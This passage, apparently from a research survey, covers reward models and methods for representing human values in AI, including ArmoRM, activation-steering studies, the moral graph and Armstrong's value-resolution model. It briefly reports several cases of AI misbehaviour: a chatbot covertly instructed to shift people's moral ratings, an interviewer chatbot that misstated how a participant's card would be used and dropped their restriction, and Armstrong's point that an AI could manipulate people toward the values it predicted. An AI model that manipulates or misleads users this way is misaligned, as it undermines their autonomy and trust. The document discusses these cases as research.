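R(c, e) = w₁(c)·r′₁(c, e) + … + w₁₉(c)·r′₁₉(c, e)

where r′ᵢ(c, e) = rᵢ(c, e) − λᵢ·v(c, e). Here rᵢ is the score on objective i and v is the score for verbosity. The subtraction is there because most of the scores rise with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative have no way to cancel this. Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset.

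### One prompt through the gating network

In the post that announced ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) run it on a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The reply is a list of nine words, with "stunning" in it twice. The calculation has four steps:

1. The gating network converts the prompt into 19 weights. The reply plays no part in this step, so every possible reply to this prompt gets the same weights.
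2. The model scores the reply on the 19 objectives. On a scale from 0 to 4, it predicts ratings of about 2.8 for helpfulness, 2.9 for correctness and 1.3 for verbosity. The actual ratings were 3, 3 and 2.
3. The verbosity correction turns the weights into a final coefficient for each original score. The three largest are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. Verbosity can end up negative because the corrections to the other objectives subtract it.
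4. The model multiplies each score by its coefficient and adds up the results. The verbosity score is about 0.36 on the model's internal scale, so it lowers the total by about 0.04.

The largest coefficient belongs to code complexity, although the request has nothing to do with code. ArmoRM's score for the reply may still be accurate, because the gating network learned only to predict which reply is better, and the code-complexity score may track something useful in ordinary prose. Correlations between scores may also have led the gating network to the wrong weights, as they led the algorithm to the wrong conclusions about the Shanghai drivers. A developer who read the coefficients as reasons would wrongly conclude that code complexity matters when judging synonyms.

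ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. ArmoRM improved most on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1), but did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so the improvement could come from the extra rating data rather than from adapting the weights to the prompt.

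### Whose priorities do the weights describe?

ArmoRM's weights describe how the reward model scores replies. They don't model the user's values, because two people who send the same prompt get the same weights. They also don't describe the priorities of a chatbot trained with ArmoRM, because training is imperfect and the chatbot also learns from other data. For example, if someone who cares most about independence asks how to stop taking a medicine, ArmoRM might put most of its weight on safety, and the chatbot might put thoroughness first.

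In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied the values that the company's model Claude expressed in its replies, using about 308,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to extract the values and found 3,307 different ones. Many depended on the task. For example, Claude often appealed to healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and to historical accuracy when discussing disputed events.

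As with the topics in Re3Culture, fixed weights could produce the same pattern if different tasks involve different values. Claude's replies may also partly echo the user's values. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in only 3%. A count of expressed values is therefore a poor guide to which values the user or the model would put first when values conflict.

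### Reading value conflicts from a model's activations

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, study conflicts between values directly, examining both the model's internals and its replies. They start from the written "constitution" that some developers use to specify which value a model should put first. They ask whether a model represents different conflicts in a shared way, so that findings about honesty versus helpfulness would also help researchers understand other conflicts, such as honesty versus privacy.

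Each of the study's 379 requests puts two of ten values in tension without naming them. In one, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest tonight without professional help, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. The model answers this request under two instructions, one to put harmlessness first and one to put helpfulness first. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scores from 0 to 100 how well each reply preserves each value. The outcome y is the difference between the two scores, so a reply that scores 80 for harmlessness and 30 for helpfulness has y = 50.

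While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Che and Wu use them to build the value model in three steps:

1. For each pair of values i and j with scored replies, fit a linear formula that predicts y from the activations. Its coefficients, scaled to length 1, give a direction wᵢⱼ.
2. Find the few axes that best capture all these directions. Together they form the shared basis A.
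3. Give each value a position on these axes, called its loading λᵢ, so that λᵢ − λⱼ is as close as possible to A·wᵢⱼ for every pair. The loadings add up to zero.

For an activation h, the predicted outcome of a conflict between values i and j is

mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · A·h

and a positive number favours value i.

The main tests use a single axis, so each value's loading is one number. Suppose the direction for harmlessness against helpfulness is 0.6 on this axis, and the direction for honesty against helpfulness is 0.4. The loading for harmlessness is then 0.6 above the loading for helpfulness, and the loading for honesty is 0.4 above it, so harmlessness has a loading 0.2 above that of honesty. This gives a prediction formula for harmlessness against honesty without using any scored replies from that conflict.

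The loadings stay the same for every prompt, and context enters only through the activation. With one axis, A·h is a single number z, and the predicted outcome is (λᵢ − λⱼ)·z. The value with the higher loading wins every conflict when z is positive and loses every conflict when z is negative. Under this formula, then, no prompt can move privacy above fairness and leave the other values in place. The experiments are less restrictive than the formula, because Che and Wu centre the activations separately for each pair and instruction. Adding a second axis changed accuracy by at most 0.017, but four of the five pairs tested involved helpfulness or autonomy, so this result is little evidence about whether one axis can separate privacy from fairness.

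### Accuracy on unseen conflicts

Che and Wu tested the method by leaving out all the scored replies for one pair of values, building the formula from other pairs and applying it to the missing one. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the chance that the formula correctly orders a reply that respects the stated priority and one that violates it. Guessing gives 0.5. They calculated AUROC separately for each instruction, so detecting which value the instruction favoured can't raise the score.

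| Model | Pairs tested | 95% interval for average accuracy | Gain over detecting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.04 (could be zero) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11 | 0.78–0.87 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 0.70–0.79 | – |
| Phi-4 | 9 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.08 |

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The last column compares the method with a simpler one that only detects whether the model is refusing to help. Mistral refused too rarely for this comparison. For conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, the formula did nearly as well as one fitted to the missing pair's own replies. It did worse when two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, conflicted.

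These figures use activations from the whole reply, by which time the model has already resolved the conflict. Che and Wu also made predictions from the prompt alone. When they used some scored replies from the target pair to set the scale, accuracy was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that had only the text. The activations therefore carry information that a simple analysis of the wording misses about how the model will resolve a conflict.

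The published accuracies leave out close calls, which Che and Wu define as replies with y between −15 and 15. This matters little for the ten original pairs, where 81% of the Qwen models' replies were decisive, but more for the six pairs of protective values, where only 46% were. All five models are also small and date from 2024.

### Steering Qwen2.5-7B, and where the method fails

Che and Wu tested whether these directions affect the model's replies by changing the activations along them in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair of values, they pushed the activations towards one value and then towards the other, using directions built without any replies from that pair. The average outcome differed by 42.8 points between the two pushes, on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference was 59.0 points with directions fitted to the target pair and 3.2 points with random directions. Outcomes shifted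 the intended way for all eight pairs tested, though only a little for honesty against wellbeing.

Part of this success is not specific to the values in conflict. When Che and Wu applied the direction from one conflict to a different one, the replies still shifted by more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The directions seem to share an axis that runs mostly from doing what the user asks to protecting somebody. This axis is more than a tendency to refuse, because removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive accuracy intact. But a general level of caution would explain many of the results without a separate position for each value.

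The failures fit this reading. Before collecting data on conflicts between protective values, Che and Wu used the first ten pairs to predict their outcomes. The predictions correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models, but got the order wrong for privacy against both honesty and fairness. Privacy appeared in only one of the ten pairs, with autonomy, and fairness in only one, with helpfulness, so an error in either pair affected every prediction about that value. When Che and Wu resampled the requests, the predicted order of honesty and privacy was still wrong 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85% of the time in Mistral.

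Adding the six new pairs helped with honesty and privacy. Fairness against privacy has a second problem in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, where its direction is almost at right angles to the shared axis, so even a correct order helps little with prediction. The remedy is to add more axes rather than more pairs.

### Selecting six values for each prompt

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also steers activations, but to produce replies that reflect several viewpoints. Its list of 31 values includes Schwartz's ten, moral theories such as utilitarianism, and ideas such as karma and honour. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scores how well each value fits the prompt. For each of the top six, the system steers a language model towards that value and has it write a comment. A final model merges the comments, picks the one a user asked for, or uses them to estimate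 how opinion divides in a population.

This is a relevance function that always returns six values. For the question of whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, it selects benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. Their scores range from 0.94 to 0.85, but the scores affect only which values are selected. The final model determines how much each comment counts when the system merges them.

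In VISPA, choosing values for each prompt contributed less than the overall results suggest. On a set of health questions, VISPA's merged replies with LLaMA2-7B covered 35.9% of the expected values, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier method. Using Schwartz's ten values for every prompt gave 35.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from other parts of the system. Across six models, selection raised coverage by an average of only 0.3 points and lowered it for two of them. Selection did help every model match the spread of human opinion, but it draws on 31 values and the fixed list has ten, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selecting values from the effect of having more to choose from.

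For the opinion questions, truthfulness was among the six selected values in 89% of cases and ranked first in 43%. This suggests that it dominates the selection, although Zheng and colleagues write that no single value does. The African ethic of ubuntu was never selected. Perhaps "truthfulness" fits the wording of almost any survey question, or the scoring model knows little about ubuntu. In either case, the counts would not show what the people answering those questions care about.

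### What happens when several values pull at once

VISPA steers towards one value per comment, so it does not address how a model combines values within one reply. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models combine values, using 500 prompts. Their instructions describe a person who holds each value at a stated strength (+2 for "strongly values", +1 for "slightly values", −1 for slight rejection and −2 for strong rejection). A judge model then ranks the reply against reference texts of known strength, which gives a score from −10 to 10 for each value.

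When the two values were similar, their effects roughly added up, and asking for strengths of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 2 shifted the reply toward the first value, as expected. Opposed values competed with each other. For example, when the instruction strongly rejected both conformity and hedonism, conformity could fall sharply while hedonism barely changed or rose slightly.

With five values at strengths of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the one at +2 largely determined the reply. When universalism was strongly valued and benevolence strongly rejected, replies expressed universalism and were close to neutral on benevolence. If the two values usually rise and fall together in a reply, an additive model should instead give all replies nearly the same score, because weights of +2 and −2 nearly cancel. Kim and colleagues define their numbers as targets for how strongly each value should show, so the numbers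 don't have to behave like weights. But a developer who writes a weighted list into a prompt can't assume that the language model will compute the weighted sum.

The influence of such an instruction also fades. In conversations of 100 turns, two models that received a target for benevolence only at the start drifted back towards neutral, even though the user's profile hadn't changed. This happened with both positive and negative targets.

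Kim and colleagues got these results with written instructions. When they steered the activations of Qwen3-32B, they could shift some values but had only limited control. This is compatible with Che and Wu's results, because Che and Wu used a different model and measured which of two conflicting values prevailed, while Kim and colleagues measured how strongly a reply expressed each value. Still, it suggests that success with one model and one kind of steering direction may not carry over to others.

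### Reasons or raters' habits?

If a gating network gives safety more weight on some prompts than on others, the difference could reflect what people care about in those situations or who rated the replies. ArmoRM's training data can't separate the two explanations. About a third of the pairs used to train its gating network come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and fewer than 4% come from HelpSteer, which 200 annotators in the United States rated. Other datasets specialise in code or in dangerous requests. A network that takes the prompt as input can probably detect which dataset the prompt resembles and learn the habits of that dataset's raters. *PrefMoE* (2026), which concerns reward models for sequences of actions, uses gating for a similar purpose, because annotators may apply different criteria without saying so.

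An AI judge's own tendencies also affect its ratings. When Kim and colleagues had several language models rate the same texts on the same values, the models disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Ranking the texts against each other reduced this to 29%. Che and Wu rescored 1,000 replies with different scoring instructions and got the same verdict 98.6% of the time, but Kimi K2.6 was the judge both times, so this doesn't show whether other models would agree.

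Researchers could test whether the weights reflect the situation or just the source of the data by training a second gating network whose only input is the name of the dataset. If it predicted preferences as well as the original, the original's weights would mostly encode where the data came from. Researchers could also have several groups rate the same replies to the same prompts, learn the weights from one group and test them on another. Weights that reflect the situation should carry over, at least between groups with similar values. But weights could also carry over for other reasons, because people and GPT-4 may share a habit such as favouring long replies.

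Changing the reasons while keeping everything else fixed would be more informative. If the person with the wasp nest mentions professional training and a protective suit, there is less reason for caution, so the weight on safety should fall or the safety scores of the replies should move closer together. If the person only rephrases the request, neither should change. The safer reply also shouldn't always be the longer or more polite one. The Deep Value Benchmark separates values from surface features in this way, but for the choices of imaginary users.

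Raters could also say what mattered to them before seeing any weights. Their answers should then be compared with each objective's weight multiplied by the difference between the two replies' scores on that objective. For the synonyms of "beautiful", probably no one would mention the complexity of the code.

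## The moral graph: asking people which value is wiser in which context

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use people's answers about what mattered to them to build a whole value model, not only to check the weights a system has learned. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should handle a difficult request, and the same people then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context. Their judgments produce a "moral graph", which ranks values separately for each context without anyone having to supply a numerical weight. In a trial with 500 Americans, large majorities approved of the process and the graph, but their approval is only indirect evidence that the graph describes their values well.

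### Values as patterns of attention

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may want a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because the person wants to honour it for its own sake.

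To make this definition usable, they record what a person pays attention to when choosing. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, had already proposed treating values as "attention policies" instead of inferring people's interests from their choices. A "values card" lists a few of these policies under a title and a short summary. Three people who say they value honesty can have different cards because one attends to doubts about the evidence for a claim, another to phrasings that a listener might misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

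The list largely serves as a grounding map, since it explains what "honesty" means in practice. But the explanation is in words, so a person or language model still has to judge how well a particular reply fits it.

### From an interview to a graph

Participants in the trial picked one of three requests that ChatGPT might receive. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks which weapons the January 6th rioters used.

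GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a card, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants got a card.

Many people produce nearly the same card, so the software merges duplicates. It searches for existing cards with similar attention policies, then uses a language model to check whether two cards would direct someone's attention to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. The trial ended with 85 distinct values.

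Klingefjord and colleagues then compare the values. They call one value wiser than another in a context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further concerns. Because this is hard for a survey respondent to judge, GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, a person pushed themselves to be disciplined and felt exhausted, then discovered through astronomy that they got further by following their curiosity.

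If enough people agree, the graph gets an edge (an arrow) from the less wise value to the wiser one, labelled with the context. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, adds that the researchers drop an edge if a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way, or if the answers are widely scattered among "wiser", "less wise", "a separate concern" and "not sure". Participants agreed that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving between them looked like a change of focus.

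PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values in each context. A small example graph has three values: discipline, curiosity and listening (finding out what is troubling the child). Everything in it is invented except the edge from discipline to curiosity in the first context.

- **When motivation is an issue:** discipline → curiosity, and listening → curiosity.
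- **When the child is upset:** discipline → curiosity, and curiosity → listening.

In each context, all three values start with a score of 1/3. In the usual version of PageRank, a value passes 85% of its score along its outgoing edges in each round and divides the other 15% equally among all the values. A value with no outgoing edge divides its whole score equally. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

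| Value | When motivation is an issue | When the child is upset |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Listening | 0.21 | 0.47 |

When the child is upset, curiosity and listening each have one incoming edge, so counting edges would leave them tied. Both score 0.43 after the first round, but in the second round listening scores 0.53 and curiosity 0.29, because listening's edge comes from a value that others already consider wise.

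This use of PageRank assumes that judgments of wisdom can be chained. Different people may have ranked curiosity above discipline and listening above curiosity, and perhaps nobody compared listening with discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption needs more testing. Their graph contained one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and they ignored its edges.

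### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in about 15 minutes. They then answered a survey, in which a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale counted as agreement.

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
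| The merged card represented them well | 95% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| They gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |

To ask about fairness, the researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues treat the 89% as the share of people who endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim than the question they describe supports, since people can consider a placement fair and still prefer their own value.

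For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations with 300 people each on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. Anthropic had used Polis to gather principles for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The moral graph scored higher on every question they compared. But its participants also had a personal conversation about their values, and that attention alone might make people feel better represented than voting on strangers' statements.

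The results on political agreement are encouraging but limited. *OpenAI x DFT* reports that Republicans endorsed the values they submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did, and that members of both parties said they would trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. Of 71 candidate edges with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. In some cases, a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but both judged a third one wiser.

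Such a case needs only two people, so it doesn't show how often the parties agree. There are also too few votes to compare Republicans with Democrats edge by edge. If 500 people judge three stories each, they cast at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges in the final graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. They identified 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more participants voted, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They had predicted this, but the result covers only one value on one topic.

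The survey barely tests the model's assumption that wisdom depends on context. The best evidence would be pairs of values where the wiser one changes with the context, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how often this happened. One of their checks even seems to be evidence against the assumption. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their own request, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The two readings are hard to separate because the software had preselected cards that resembled each participant's own value. A context such as "when advising someone in distress" can also apply to more than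 one request.

The trial also stopped before training a model, so the 500 participants rated a process and a diagram. *OpenAI x DFT* predicts that satisfaction will fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a small grant to train an open-source model.

### Full-stack alignment and thick models of value

The three researchers later joined a much larger group to argue that AI needs richer models of this kind in general. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They worry mainly that values lose their content as they pass from one level to the next. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, a social media platform measures this as daily active users, and in the market it becomes quarterly revenue.

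They blame the loss partly on how engineers and economists represent values. A utility function or preference ordering leaves out the reasons for a choice, so putting career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Free text, such as a written list of principles for a chatbot, can state reasons but leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the concepts.

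Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which include an account of what values are and how they relate to each other. They set three criteria. A thick model should be harder to distort, so that a system doesn't treat compulsive scrolling as connection. It should represent shared norms and collective goals as well as individual wants. It should also allow the reasons behind values to be applied in unforeseen situations.

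They describe several ways to make a model thicker. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, as the values cards do, or require a link to real practices, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it. They can also check whether a principle holds up from many people's standpoints, or admit a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might improve on both honesty and tact by explaining when each should come first.

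Most of the examples Edelman and colleagues give are proposals. An assistant asked about healthy living would find out whether the user cares about vitality and joy or about biomarkers. A content moderator that understood norms wouldn't ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. An AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improve customers' lives. Edelman and colleagues also discuss AI systems that negotiate with each other and regulators that must act as fast as AI systems do. They acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". The moral graph is their main worked example.

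Edelman and colleagues' criticism of utility functions is strongest against those that only rank options. The value models that Osman and d'Inverno or de Font-Reaulx propose use numbers too, but they also record what a value means or which further value it serves. Edelman and colleagues treat this extra information as borrowed from thick models, so the dispute is partly about labels.

The criticism of free text also applies, to some extent, to values cards. A card gives a chatbot more guidance than "be helpful", but a language model still has to decide what counts as a sign of genuine curiosity, for example. A reader who replied to the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* argued similarly that the choice of format mainly determines where explicit human deliberation ends and the model's opaque common sense takes over. Researchers could test how much the cards help by giving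 several language models the same card, then the same one-line principle, and seeing which leads the models to agree more about the best reply.

### How much does the interviewer contribute?

In the one full transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a participant first says that the girl would be committing murder. After several questions about the participant's own life, the chatbot offers a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects to encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow what the participant considers a false religion. The chatbot replies that the card applies only to ChatGPT's interactions with this participant, which was wrong because the trial was building one graph for everybody. The participant then accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ends the interview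 without adding the restriction.

Klingefjord and colleagues let participants edit their cards, and participants overwhelmingly endorsed them. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else. But this approval doesn't reliably show whether the chatbot influenced their answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

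Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain the change because the chatbot always pushed in that direction, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Ratings didn't change after conversations with the neutral chatbot, but it avoided moral topics altogether, so this result doesn't show that a values interview would leave people's views unchanged if the interviewer wasn't trying to persuade them. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested are more like such an interviewer, since they discussed dilemmas without recommending anything, and they did shift people's reported priorities for a short time. Rahman and colleagues also found that participants' written advice retained words and ideas from their conversations. A values card could pick up the interviewer's ideas in the same way.

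The story step is a second point at which GPT-4 can influence the result. The researchers wrote their prompts so that each transition would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they list bias from the model as a limitation. A story about someone who followed every new curiosity and never finished anything might have led participants to vote for discipline. Randomly assigning participants to stories that run in opposite directions would show how much the votes depend on the story. The forum reader who commented on the format of values also asked whether the researchers had data on how reasonable changes to the process affect the results.

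A blind comparison would also be more informative than asking people whether they like their card. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants saw two charts of their own values, one from a questionnaire and one inferred by a language model from their chats, without knowing which was which. Three-quarters said the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Participants in a moral graph study could try to pick their own card out of several.

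Even an accurate account of what someone cares about may not be enough to predict their decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and GPT-5 then predicted their answers to 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the errors examined, an audit found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

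Those interviews covered broad psychological themes, whereas the moral graph's interviewer asks about one request, so its cards may better predict choices about that request. Klingefjord and colleagues haven't tested this, but they could ask participants to choose between replies to the girl or the parent and check whether each participant's cards predict the choice.

### Disagreement behind the word "wiser"

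Republicans and Democrats in the trial agreed on what a chatbot should attend to when somebody asks about abortion, such as opportunities to consult trusted mentors, but they did not come to agree about abortion itself. A participant who hopes the mentors will talk a girl out of an abortion and one who hopes they will support her decision can both vote for that value. In the part of the graph that deals with religion, the winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which would have ChatGPT consider the user's own relationship with their faith and conscience. The claim that abortion is murder has dropped out because the process treats it as an ideological statement and looks for a value underneath, though the participant who made the claim might consider it the most important part of their answer.

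A good practical defence of this approach is that a chatbot has to reply to the girl whether or not the country ever settles the question, and people who disagree about abortion may still agree on what a decent reply would be. The process also leaves some disagreements visible, because it creates no edge between two values when people disagree about which is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts which are really about power may have no wiser value to resolve them, and they suggest separate models or a vote for those cases.

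With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 edges cover less than 3% of them. Two values may have no edge between them because people disagreed, because they saw the values as separate concerns, or because too few people compared them. Storing the votes for every pair, including those without an edge, would make it possible to tell these cases apart.

### A ranking doesn't say how much to give up

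Suppose the child in the worked example is upset, so listening ranks above curiosity. One reply to the parent scores 0.9 on listening and 0.2 on curiosity, and another scores 0.7 on listening and 0.8 on curiosity. A chatbot that follows only the top-ranked value gives the first reply, although the second is nearly as good on listening and far better on curiosity. In an additive model, the first reply is better only if listening has more than three times the weight of curiosity. The graph records that listening is wiser, but not the ratio of the two weights.

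The PageRank scores don't measure how much anyone cares about either value, because the ratio between them can change even when the votes don't. In the example, listening scores about 1.4 times as much as curiosity when values pass on 85% of their scores, but the ratio would be about 1.2 if they passed on 50%.

Klingefjord and colleagues would answer that a wiser value already accounts for the trade-off. If listening covers what matters about curiosity when a child is upset, a reply that neglects curiosity shouldn't score 0.9 on listening. This works when people can find such a value, but it moves the trade-off into the wording of the card, which a language model has to interpret. It doesn't help with curiosity and a healthy family environment, which participants left unranked because each matters in its own way, so a parent with one free evening still has to divide it between them.

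## Conflicting values, and the problem of telling a value from a mistake

In the moral graph, participants judge which of two values is wiser. People judge their own values in a similar way. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes and wish that she didn't, and an assistant acting for her has to decide how much her enjoyment should still count. Stuart Armstrong's post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) formally models such conflicts. The model needs a weight for every value, but Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that behaviour alone can't determine these weights.

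### Values that endorse or reject other values

In Armstrong's model, a value is a statement a person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "Short-term values are less important". Each value v has a weight w(v) from 0 to 100 and endorsements θ(v, x) from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full approval), where x can be a reward function or any value other than v.

A "resolution function" takes the weights, the endorsements and the person's environment and returns a single reward function for an AI to maximise. Armstrong says the result of an adequate one must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value must strongly influence that result unless the person's other values strongly oppose it. The second condition also covers values about values. He prefers an adequate method to an elegant one because elegant theories such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only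 pleasure and pain, leave out much of what people care about.

In the basic version, each reward function R gets the coefficient

max(0, Σ w(v)·θ(v, R))

where the sum runs over all values. The final reward is the sum of the reward functions multiplied by their coefficients. The minimum of zero is there because Armstrong distinguishes "I want to be fat" from "I don't want to care about my weight". The first approves of the opposite of the reward for being thin. The second only rejects the reward for being thin, so it can cancel a wish to be thin but can't create a wish to be fat.

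When some values include endorsements of others, the model first adjusts the weights. It takes the values one at a time, in some order. For each value, it starts with that value's own weight, adds the adjusted weight of every earlier value multiplied by the earlier value's endorsement of the current one, and sets any negative total to zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

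### A smoker who rejects her liking

Suppose the smoker has three values, with invented weights:

- "I like smoking" has weight 60 and approves of the reward for smoking.
- "I don't want to like smoking" has weight 40 and fully rejects the first value.
- "I want to be healthy" has weight 30 and approves of the reward for health.

If she smokes, the smoking reward is 1 and the health reward is 0. If she quits, they swap. In half of all orders, the rejection comes before the liking and cuts the liking's weight to 60 − 40 = 20, and in the other half the liking comes first and keeps its weight of 60. The average is 40, which is more than the 30 for health, so the AI would help her keep smoking.

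The result changes if her second value is against the reward for smoking instead of the liking. The coefficient for smoking is then 60 − 40 = 20, so health outweighs smoking. Few people could say whether they object to liking cigarettes or to letting the pleasure count, but the model has to specify which.

Averaging also limits how far a rejection can lower the liking's weight. The liking comes first in half the orders, so its weight can't fall below 30, however strong the rejection is. But if the list contained two rejections, each with a weight of at least 60, the liking would come first in only a third of the orders and its weight would fall to 20. The liking's weight therefore depends on whether the list treats "I don't want to like smoking" and "I don't want to be a smoker" as one value or two.

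A reader of the post suggested sorting values into levels. Values on level 0 concern rewards, and values on each higher level concern only those on the level directly below. The method works down from the top, so the smoker's rejection of her liking always applies before the liking counts. The liking ends up at 20 and health outweighs it, the opposite of Armstrong's result. Levels also prevent values from endorsing each other in a circle.

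People can still hold values that reject each other, such as "I should resist my urges" and "I should stop policing myself". The reader's proposal would put a copy of each on every level. If both have weight 50 and fully reject each other, their weights alternate between 50 and 0 from the top level down, so the final answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. The reader anticipated such cases and thought that a failure to settle might be a useful way to handle contradictions. Armstrong's method does give an answer, a weight of 25 for each value, but that answer conflicts with both.

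### Values that a person hasn't considered yet

A person may not yet have formed a weight that the AI needs. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. A description that begins "lazy people can cheat by..." would turn them against it, while one that begins "efficient people can optimise by..." would not. He proposes using the expected weight across possible futures in which the person has formed a view and the AI hasn't steered them towards it. He leaves open how to define those futures, which he calls a critical problem.

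The same method can correct some errors. A person may want to be slim only because they expect it to make them happy. If the AI predicts that they would stop caring about slimness once they learned that it didn't make them happy, slimness gets a low expected weight and happiness a high one.

The average of the weights a person might end up giving a value can be a poor guide if their view will settle at one extreme. If the weight is equally likely to end up at 0 or 10, the model uses 5, and the person will disagree with the AI in either case. Armstrong notes that if people also want to agree with the AI's account of them, the AI has a reason to manipulate them into having the weights it predicted.

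### Why behaviour can't separate a reward from a planner

Armstrong thinks an AI could infer the existing weights from evidence such as how often a person indulges and whether they feel ashamed afterwards, given suitable assumptions about how people behave. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why the AI needs these assumptions.

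In this model, the observer already knows the person's policy π, which says what the person does in every possible state, so further watching would add nothing. A pair (p, R) represents the person. R is a reward function, and p is a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find the right pair among those that satisfy p(R) = π.

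Every reward function belongs to some such pair. Choose any R, and let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. That planner is contrived, but there is a more troubling one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

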